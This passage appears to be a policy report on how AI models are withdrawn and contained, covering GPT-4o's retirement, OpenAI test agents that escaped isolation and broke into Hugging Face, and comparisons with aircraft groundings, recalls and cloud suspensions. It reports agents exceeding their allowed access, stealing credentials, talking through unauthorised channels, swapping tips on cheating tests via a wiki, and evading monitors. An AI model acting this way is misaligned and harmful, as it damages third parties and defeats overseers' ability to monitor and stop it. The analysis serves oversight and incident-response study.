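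OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o on 29 January 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, about 800,000 people still chose it each day. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and a woman told the BBC that she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, as Small (2026) recounts. By then the company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that named GPT-4o, and a victims' group had collected roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving this model.

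Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported a few days before the model's retirement that some users were building their own versions of it. A government that ordered the withdrawal of a popular chatbot could expect the same resistance. It would have one advantage over OpenAI, because a company under a binding order cannot restore the model to calm its customers, as OpenAI could.

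### What keeps running after a withdrawal

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, the model stayed available through the API. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, thought a small group of users might move to other chat services that used the API. The final retirement was also staggered, with separate dates for ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the ChatGPT dates, VentureBeat (2025) reported the first of the API dates, and OpenAI's developer documentation lists the last.

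| Where GPT-4o ran | End of access |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for most users | 13 February 2026 |
| API, the chat-only version | 16 February 2026 |
| Custom chatbots in business and education accounts | 3 April 2026 |
| API, dated versions and customers' fine-tuned copies | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |

Dated versions exist because businesses do not want their software to change whenever ChatGPT does. Customers who had fixed their software to an older version of GPT-4o never received the April 2025 update. But if customers have fixed their software to the faulty version, rolling back ChatGPT does not protect them, and the developer has to shut that version down as well. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". It gave three months for GPT-4o's dated versions, and one developer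 complained on its forum about the missing notice. Some customers may be able to keep a model running after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

A fine-tuned copy is a model that a customer has trained further on its own data. The copy has its own altered weights, so rolling back the original does not remove the fault from the copy. OpenAI hosts these copies and shuts them down along with the model they came from, so it can reach them easily if it remembers to include them. Copies run by resellers are harder to reach, because a change to OpenAI's router does not affect those that Microsoft runs on Azure.

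A rollback can also disrupt AI agents in the middle of a task. If an agent is halfway through moving a company's files when its model changes, the earlier version has to continue from a plan it did not make, and the agent may repeat steps or leave the job half done. If engineers stop the agent instead, the files are left partly moved. A rollback also cannot recall an email the agent has sent or restore a record it has deleted. Even in an ordinary chat, the withdrawn version's replies stay in the conversation, where they can influence the next reply.

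### Promises and drills

There is little public evidence that developers have become faster at withdrawing models since 2025. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, had tested this in the past year, and had held a live emergency drill. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered yes to all three questions, but it has no published safety framework that the institute could use to confirm its answers.

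OpenAI ticked none of the boxes and instead wrote that it can roll back models globally, citing the GPT-4o case as proof. That rollback took twice as long as the survey's limit and was more than a year old when the index came out in July 2026. OpenAI had given nearly the same answer to the Future of Life Institute (2025) for an earlier edition. Anthropic referred the institute to its policy documents. For this question, the index prints no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta.

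Developers' published frameworks are no more specific about time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident response plan with teams to investigate and contain problems. xAI writes in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk. NVIDIA's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions rolling back or discontinuing a model and recommends regular safety drills. None of these passages sets a deadline. A developer has some reason to avoid one, since the right speed depends on the danger and a rushed rollback can break the service, but it could still publish how long its last drill took.

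*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that companies have revoked access to models in comparatively minor incidents, and recommends regular simulations to keep staff familiar with the procedure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for exercises for AI-specific emergencies and for tools that can automatically return a model to a "known-safe" version. Such tools work only if someone has tested the old version for the fault in question, and in April 2025 OpenAI's release process had no such test.

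## How OpenAI's agents were found and stopped after breaking into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at Hugging Face knew at the time whose agents they were, and OpenAI realised only a week after the attack ended that it was responsible. In the Fable 5 and GPT-4o cases, by contrast, everyone involved knew from the start which model to withdraw and who ran it.

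### An internal test on other people's computers

OpenAI was testing the agents internally on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached the internet. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part, with its usual safeguards reduced for the test.

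The case is still relevant to containment because the agents were acting on other people's computers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to find out what was attacking it and who could switch it off, just as it would have if the agents had been a commercial product. OpenAI was better placed to help than most developers because it ran the agents itself and had records of what they did.

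Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### From the intrusion to the shutdown

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, taken between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary. The agents spent the first two days preparing on outside services, then got into Hugging Face's own systems on Saturday 11 July and spread through them over the weekend.

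Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from noise, flagged the break-in. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. The date they first noticed is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests it noticed on the Saturday. Hugging Face's own notice of Thursday 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), placed the detection "earlier this week", which sounds more like Monday. The company has since changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may have delayed its response.

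According to the notice, an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model carried out the break-in. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

After the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents broke into OpenAI's internal research network. OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual use of accounts there and raised an alarm on Sunday 19 July at 12:03 UTC. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs at 17:37.

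On Monday 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the prototype's model family, and they had locked away the weights. Two days later the company stopped all training and inference for the prototype and the models derived from it. On 29 July it found one more little-used version from the same family and shut it down.

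OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report on 26 August, gives the same dates for the alarm, the link and the announcement, and so does Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Reuters had reported in July that staff found the clues over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them.

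The account of what happened inside OpenAI after 13 July comes largely from the company, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. Separately, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July and so ends before the company's alarm.

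### Where the time went

The table sorts these events into the parts of containment time. The ranges reflect the doubt about when Hugging Face noticed the break-in.

| Part of containment time | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agents' first recorded action to Hugging Face noticing | 2 to 4 days |
| Tracing | Hugging Face noticing to the link with OpenAI | 7 to 9 days |
| Decision and action | OpenAI's alarm to the first stopped test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
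| Verification | The first stopped runs to the shutdown of the last known version | 10 days |

Detection and tracing together took about 11 days, and OpenAI began switching off the tests within six hours of its alarm. Switching them off sooner would have helped OpenAI, because during those six hours the agents read 956 secrets stored on its systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. It would not have helped Hugging Face, which had ended the attack six days earlier.

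Verification took almost as long as detection and tracing. There is no sign that the version found on 29 July was doing any harm, but OpenAI took more than a week to find all of its own models on its own machines.

The table flatters OpenAI's decisions, because it starts with the attack. The company had several earlier chances to stop the agents:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised channel to communicate with other agents, and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the next security incident did not grasp what this meant.
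- On 27 June, a security alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The June decision looks the most harmful, because responders had detected the activity, knew which test it came from, and could have stopped that test about two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

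### Tracing an attack to a model

Hugging Face had thousands of records of what the agents did, but these did not identify the model. A company under attack sees commands and network addresses. Many capable models could write the same commands, and the addresses led first to other companies' services that the agents had worked through. Hugging Face thought the model might be either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

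Safeguards on other companies' models also hindered the investigation, because Hugging Face staff had to feed real attack commands into a language model to analyse the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's filters about two weeks earlier to get the model back online, although nobody has shown that this change caused the refusals. Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. It says this let it do in hours what would usually take days.

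Even a perfect analysis of Hugging Face's records might not have shown who was running the agents. The server name was a strong clue, but it is unclear when investigators found it or whether they recognised it. Proof came from comparing both companies' evidence, which took about a day once they were discussing the same incident. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face voluntarily, which a criminal running the agents on a private copy of an open-weight model would not have done.

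### Who had to act

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers but could not switch them off. OpenAI could, but it could not repair Hugging Face's systems or cancel credentials that other companies had issued.

Those other companies mattered because the agents had found passwords and access keys that users had left exposed online. In a July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used these to enter four accounts on four services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and stage files and another to store data, and they only read what was in the other two. OpenAI contacted the services' owners, who could revoke the credentials. At Modal, a cloud computing company, the agents took over a customer's unprotected application and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not breached, so the customer had to fix the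 weakness. JFrog, which makes software that OpenAI used in its test environment, had to repair flaws that the agents had discovered.

An episode on a German programming wiki shows what can happen when the victim has fewer resources. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits to the largely dormant site over about two months to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. In June the moderators began deleting the pages, and one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI came to the site. The independent researchers who uncovered the episode inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. The evidence is circumstantial, but it fits the Hugging Face case, where the agents moved on to another target after their victim shut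 them out.

### What the government did before the disclosure

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. A July Reuters investigation, published by CTech as *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, found that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted it. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation, and the bureau declined to comment. Nothing published so far shows that any official helped to detect, trace or stop the agents.

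On 23 July, after the announcement, an official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Within days, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. On 31 July, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, one from each party, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they worried that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

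An official with contacts at the leading developers could perhaps have shortened the search. Once Hugging Face knew which credentials the agents had stolen, the FBI could have asked the few companies capable of building such agents to search their own systems for those credentials. A match of this kind connected the two investigations on 20 July. Asking would have meant sharing sensitive information with companies that were all possible culprits, and they might have refused to look. There is no public sign that anyone tried this approach.

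American law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Congress had passed no law on reporting AI incidents and that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* noted that these rules may not apply to an unreleased internal model.

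A duty to report would have added little after 20 July, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. It could have helped if it had covered the warnings in May and June, or the wiki episode. OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters reported it, and has argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since revised its emergency response. Software now monitors many of its internal training runs and tests, reading each model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and checking its actions. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools to stop a test when nobody answers the page, and it eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for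 severe issues".

If the company had followed this rule on 19 July and paged staff as soon as the alarm went off, the staff would have had to pause the tests by 12:33 UTC, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Under the new rule, staff also need grounds for letting a suspicious run continue, rather than grounds for stopping it. In June, the staff on call saw no need to stop the run.

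The rule might not have stopped the June run. That alarm was real, and responders correctly traced it to a test, but they thought the activity could continue. The 30-minute limit applies only to the most serious alerts, and in August OpenAI was still deciding which behaviour would count as serious. Its response plan is also meant to settle who has authority to stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

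OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving the monitor's ability to spot the same kinds of behaviour. Unfamiliar misbehaviour would be harder to catch. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its own monitoring in ten trials, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in every trial and never caught 20 of the others.

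Newer models may also be harder to monitor. Nolan reported that, in OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra, the model it released in September, the chain of thought revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour. With less evidence, a monitor will probably miss more misbehaviour, and the 30-minute limit starts only once the monitor has paged somebody.

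## What aircraft groundings and product recalls show

Aviation regulators, software firms and vehicle makers have had longer to practise withdrawing products than AI developers, who have had only a few years. Some of their recent cases also began with faulty software. The closest parallels are the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, a CrowdStrike security update and Waymo's driverless taxis.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

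A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its remaining MAX jets, and so did other airlines. Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding* reports that 393 aircraft were grounded worldwide. China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX on 11 March, and the European Union's regulator followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, kept allowing it to fly. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, announced on 12 March that the agency had no basis for a grounding, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

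The FAA reversed its position and grounded the Boeing 737 Max three days after the second crash. Canada had acted a few hours earlier (Miller and Gillies, 2019, *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes*). By then more than 40 countries had imposed bans. The FAA (2019) told other regulators that investigators had found similarities between the two accidents. AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* reports that the new evidence came from the crash site and refined satellite data, and that Boeing itself recommended a worldwide suspension.

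The order covered American airlines everywhere and all airlines in US territory. Jets already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, according to Justia's *Federal Aviation Administration March 18, 2019* (2019), a listing of official notices. The ban therefore grounded the MAX jets it covered within hours without interrupting any flights. An order to stop AI agents could include a similar clause, so that an agent moving a company's files finishes or reverses the current step before it shuts down.

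Officials could ground the MAX this quickly because of arrangements that long predated it. Every airliner has a registration number and a known operator, and every airline needs a licence, so regulators knew whom to call. Airliners also need airports and air traffic control, so a country can enforce a ban against foreign airlines as well as its own. After a crash, investigators can use wreckage, flight recorders and tracking data to work out whether two accidents have the same cause.

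Other countries could also act without waiting for Washington because they controlled their own airspace. For a hosted AI model, the nearest equivalent is to block access from inside the country, but users can get round a block much more easily than an airline can fly a banned jet undetected.

Containment time starts with the first harm, which was the Lion Air crash, so the United States took 135 days to ground the aircraft, not three. Carrying out the order took only the last few hours. For the rest of the time, regulators were either unaware that the two crashes had a common cause or, after 10 March, deciding whether they had enough evidence of one. The countries that acted first did so on suspicion and turned out to be right. The FAA's extra day or two seems to have caused no deaths, but 157 people died because the jets stayed in service after the first crash.

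Grounding an aircraft type after every accident would be unreasonable, since most accidents have causes that do not affect the rest of the fleet. But aviation has some of the best accident data of any industry, and regulators still acted only after a second disaster. A government that hopes to stop a dangerous AI system before its first disaster would have to act on much weaker evidence.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months, the longest in commercial aviation, according to Shepardson and Johnson (2020), in *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes*. The FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020, but airlines had to install revised software, complete other required work and retrain their pilots before flying the jets again. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) says that the agency would approve each US airline's training programme and inspect each newly built jet in person.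 Boeing had 450 finished jets waiting for delivery when the ban ended, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020).

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of attack. The company regularly sends it small files that define what it looks for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released one of these files to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The file contained an error that made Windows crash.

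CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it, at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That was far faster than any withdrawal of an AI model described so far. But about 8.5 million devices had crashed, including computers at hospitals and airlines, or more than 100,000 devices for each minute the file was available. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft for the total, which Microsoft said was under 1 per cent of Windows devices.

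The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet downloaded the file. Many of the others kept crashing, restarting and loading the same file again. CrowdStrike could send them a corrected file only if they stayed online long enough to receive it. For those that did not, CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a workaround, which was to start each computer in a special recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

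On 29 July, more than ten days after the withdrawal, about 99 per cent of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That was close to normal, because the number online varies by about 1 per cent from week to week.

Stopping the distribution of a harmful product is therefore a separate job from undoing the harm, which can take far longer. The same would be true of a hosted AI model. Suppose a popular coding model has been putting a subtle security flaw into the programs it writes. Withdrawing the model would stop it from writing more flawed code, but customers would still have to find and repair, one at a time, the flawed programs they had already installed or sold.

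They would also have less information than CrowdStrike's customers, who could run a search that listed the affected computers. An AI developer may have kept records of its model's answers, but it usually cannot tell which ones customers used or where the code ended up. A government order that only required the developer to withdraw the model would leave all this work undone. The order would also need to require the developer to warn customers and help them search for the damage.

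CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage with a staged release. It relied on an automated checker to approve the update and did not test it on a running computer, according to The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned*. If the company had first sent the update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and stopped there, about 85,000 would have needed attention. CrowdStrike has since promised to improve its testing and give customers more control over when updates arrive.

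As with Knight Capital's trading software in 2012, the damage spread too fast for officials to have helped.

### Waymo's freeway pauses and recalls

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's internal safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day, according to the company's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also shows how a recall works when the maker controls every vehicle.

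Under American law, a car can be recalled without going back to a garage. The maker reports the safety defect to NHTSA, says how many vehicles have it and provides a remedy. The maker of an ordinary car also has to notify the owners, some of whom never respond. Waymo owned all 3,871 cars in this recall, so it could install the remedy itself without having to contact other owners.

Waymo first restricted freeway driving, which removed the immediate danger while engineers worked on new software. It began loading the software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June, 41 days after the restriction. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one.

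NHTSA allows a maker to announce a recall before it has a fix. In its first report, on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements only in general terms. It described the finished remedy in an amended report on 2 July. When Waymo recalled its cars that spring because they might drive into floodwater, it had already narrowed the conditions in which they could operate, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records. NHTSA still required a further report describing the final remedy.

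The construction-zone fix did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, another car drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury.

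On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard and said the restriction would remain until Waymo showed it had taken effective corrective action. The order became public only on 17 November, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

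California could act quickly because Waymo needs a permit from the DMV, and the DMV added a restriction to that permit. But the DMV's power ends at the state border. Waymo also offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company chose to stop those too, but kept its cars running on city streets everywhere.

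Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the first, which concerned closed freeway lanes. The second concerned cars that did not respond properly to hand signals from police at junctions, and Waymo had already finished that update on 6 November. The recalls therefore covered both a danger that the company believed it had fixed and one that it could only avoid by keeping its cars off certain roads.

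Waymo also had trouble with an earlier fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* says the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025 to stop them passing school buses that were letting children on or off. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

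Waymo could update its whole fleet in about two weeks, but it could take months of driving to discover that an update had failed. Central control of a fleet speeds up a fix but does little to help verify that it works. This matters most when the company that wrote the fix also decides whether it is good enough. Judging by its filing, Waymo decided for itself when to return to freeways in June. In November, it had to satisfy California first, which is closer to how the FAA treated the 737 MAX.

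California also set some emergency procedures in advance when it adopted rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. The rules require companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Those officials can also tell a company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes. A firefighter can use this power without proving that the cars are defective. None of the AI developers' emergency plans discussed earlier sets a comparable deadline.

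### How a widely used AI model compares

The table sets these cases beside a hosted AI model with many users.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | CrowdStrike update | Waymo on freeways | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of users | Every aircraft and airline | Customers can list affected computers | Waymo owns every car | Developer or reseller knows the accounts, but often not the people behind them |
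| Substitute | Other types of aircraft | The corrected file | City streets or a human driver | Rival models and older versions |
| Trigger for action | Two similar crashes | Computers crashing | Repeated entry into closed lanes | No agreed trigger |
| Proof needed to return | New software, retrained pilots, FAA checks | The company's own checks | Evidence that satisfies California | No general standard |
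| Harm from withdrawal | Cancelled flights, undelivered jets | Very little | Slower journeys | Broken applications, lost work |

A hosted model meets the need for a register of users fairly well, because the developer and its resellers can close every account even if they cannot name every user. Closing only the accounts of a particular group is harder, as Anthropic found when the government told it to exclude foreigners.

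An airline that flew an older Boeing instead of a MAX avoided the faulty software, but the replacement for a dangerous AI model may be dangerous in the same way. Anthropic's tests of rival models suggested this after the Fable 5 order. A regulator would have to check the likely substitutes before it could know what a withdrawal would achieve.

Withdrawing a product can also lead to more deaths if the product is safer than what replaces it. Rivers cites Waymo's own claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is even roughly right, withdrawing all Waymo cars would put passengers in more dangerous ones. California's narrower order avoided this. The same reasoning favours switching off one feature of an AI model over withdrawing the whole model, at least where the developer can disable that feature separately.

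The hardest part of aviation's approach to copy for AI is the proof required before a grounded aircraft can return to service. Investigators traced the MAX crashes to a particular piece of software, so the FAA could check whether the new version still behaved that way. Fable 5 came back after Anthropic added a filter against one reported jailbreak, but no test could show that users would never find another. A regulator that demanded such proof would never let a withdrawn model return, while one that accepted the developer's word would risk a repeat of what happened with Waymo, whose cars returned to freeways in June and were driving into closed lanes again by the autumn.

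Recall reports would be easier to copy. Waymo had to state how many cars had the defect, when it learned of each incident, what it had restricted and whether it had a remedy yet. An AI developer could file the same kind of report for a faulty model, listing the affected versions, the resellers offering them, the customers' fine-tuned copies and the date each version or copy stopped running. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, for example, did not reach every place where versions of that model ran. The report would not make a shutdown faster, but officials could use it to see what was still running and to check later whether the remedy had worked.

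### Copies that anyone can make

Groundings and recalls depend on somebody being able to count the things to be stopped. Waymo could report that it had updated all 3,871 cars. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot give a comparable number, because people pass copies on without telling anyone. They can also alter and rename a copy, so an investigator who finds it may not recognise it. Anyone who has the weights can make another copy in the time it takes to transfer the file, without the factory that Boeing needs to build another jet. A hosted model would have the same problem if somebody stole its weights.

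Recalls also depend on owners who want the defect removed. Airlines wanted their aircraft to be safe, and CrowdStrike's customers wanted their computers working again. But a criminal who downloaded a model because it is good at breaking into networks would have no reason to install a safer version, even if the developer published one the next day.

A copied model is much easier to hide than an airliner, but it still needs a computer powerful enough to run it. For the largest models, that usually means expensive chips, which many users rent.

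## Cutting off computing power through cloud providers and data centres

A company that rents out computers can cut off a customer without knowing anything about the model the customer runs. Cloud providers routinely do this when customers don't pay. In 2025 Microsoft cut off two large organisations for other reasons. Only one had time to prepare, which greatly affected the result.

### Two suspensions by Microsoft in 2025

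On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and said that its terms of service prohibited this use. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) reports that on 25 September Microsoft announced it had switched off specific military subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

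Microsoft made its announcement 50 days after the article, but the unit, known as Unit 8200, appears to have moved its data within days. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, which reproduces part of the *Guardian*'s later coverage, reports that the calls had been stored in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to a request for comment. There is no sign that the surveillance stopped after Microsoft ended its part in it.

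Two months earlier, Microsoft had suspended services to Nayara Energy, a mostly Russian-owned Indian oil refiner that the European Union had sanctioned on 18 July. Staff could no longer open their email or reach company data, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Reuters' sources, cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, date the suspension to about 22 July, while Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) dates it to 28 July.

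Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to suspend its services. The court issued notice of the case on 28 July, and Microsoft restored everything at 10am on 30 July, shortly before the hearing, so the judge never had to decide whether the suspension was lawful. During the suspension, Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for new email accounts, but Rediff could not recover the messages and files in Microsoft's cloud. Nayara was also cutting production at the time, but that was because the sanctions had driven shipowners away and it was short of fuel storage.

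Israel's Unit 8200 had seven weeks' warning and moved its data elsewhere. Nayara says it had no notice, and it could not move its data because it had already lost access. Given warning, a company running a harmful model on rented machines could do what Unit 8200 did and copy the model's weights to another provider. The provider therefore has good reason to cut off access before explaining why.

The drawback is that a customer suspended by mistake cannot object beforehand. Nayara has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, so a longer suspension could have affected many people besides its staff. A provider can limit the harm by freezing the customer's machines without deleting anything, so that it can restore the service quickly if the suspension was a mistake.

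### What a provider can switch off

When a customer rents computing power, the provider's software usually divides each physical computer into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The provider can stop any of them without the customer's password. Suspending the account prevents the customer from logging in or starting new machines, but programs already running may continue until the provider stops them.

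In an emergency, the provider could begin by cutting the machines' network connections. This would stop an agent from reaching its victims while preserving its files for investigators. Deleting the machines immediately would also stop the agent, but it would destroy evidence of what else the agent had done and which other accounts it held.

The owner of a colocation data centre has less control. Customers there install their own machines or lease capacity from somebody else. The owner controls the doors, cables and electricity but usually has no access to the software.

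Axios points out that the most capable AI systems run across many computers, so switching off a single server may achieve little. A provider can list every machine under one account, but not the machines that the same customer rents from a competitor, or from the same provider under another name.

### Why providers see so little of what a model does

Cloud providers know who pays for each account, which machines the customer uses and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could work out more from data they already collect. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from inference rises and falls as people use the model. A provider could probably tell the two apart and estimate how much computing power each consumed. But it would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what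 data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

A provider could not use these measurements to tell an agent that breaks into hospital computers from one that fixes software bugs, because both might use the same model on the same number of chips. The difference is in the text going in and out, which customers normally encrypt in transit. AWS can run automated checks on that text in Bedrock, where it operates the models itself. But if a customer rents a bare machine and installs its own model, the provider would have to search the machine to find out what the model was doing.

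Providers promise not to look at customers' content, and Microsoft says it kept that promise even while investigating the Israeli unit. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had searched its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's content. These records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments.

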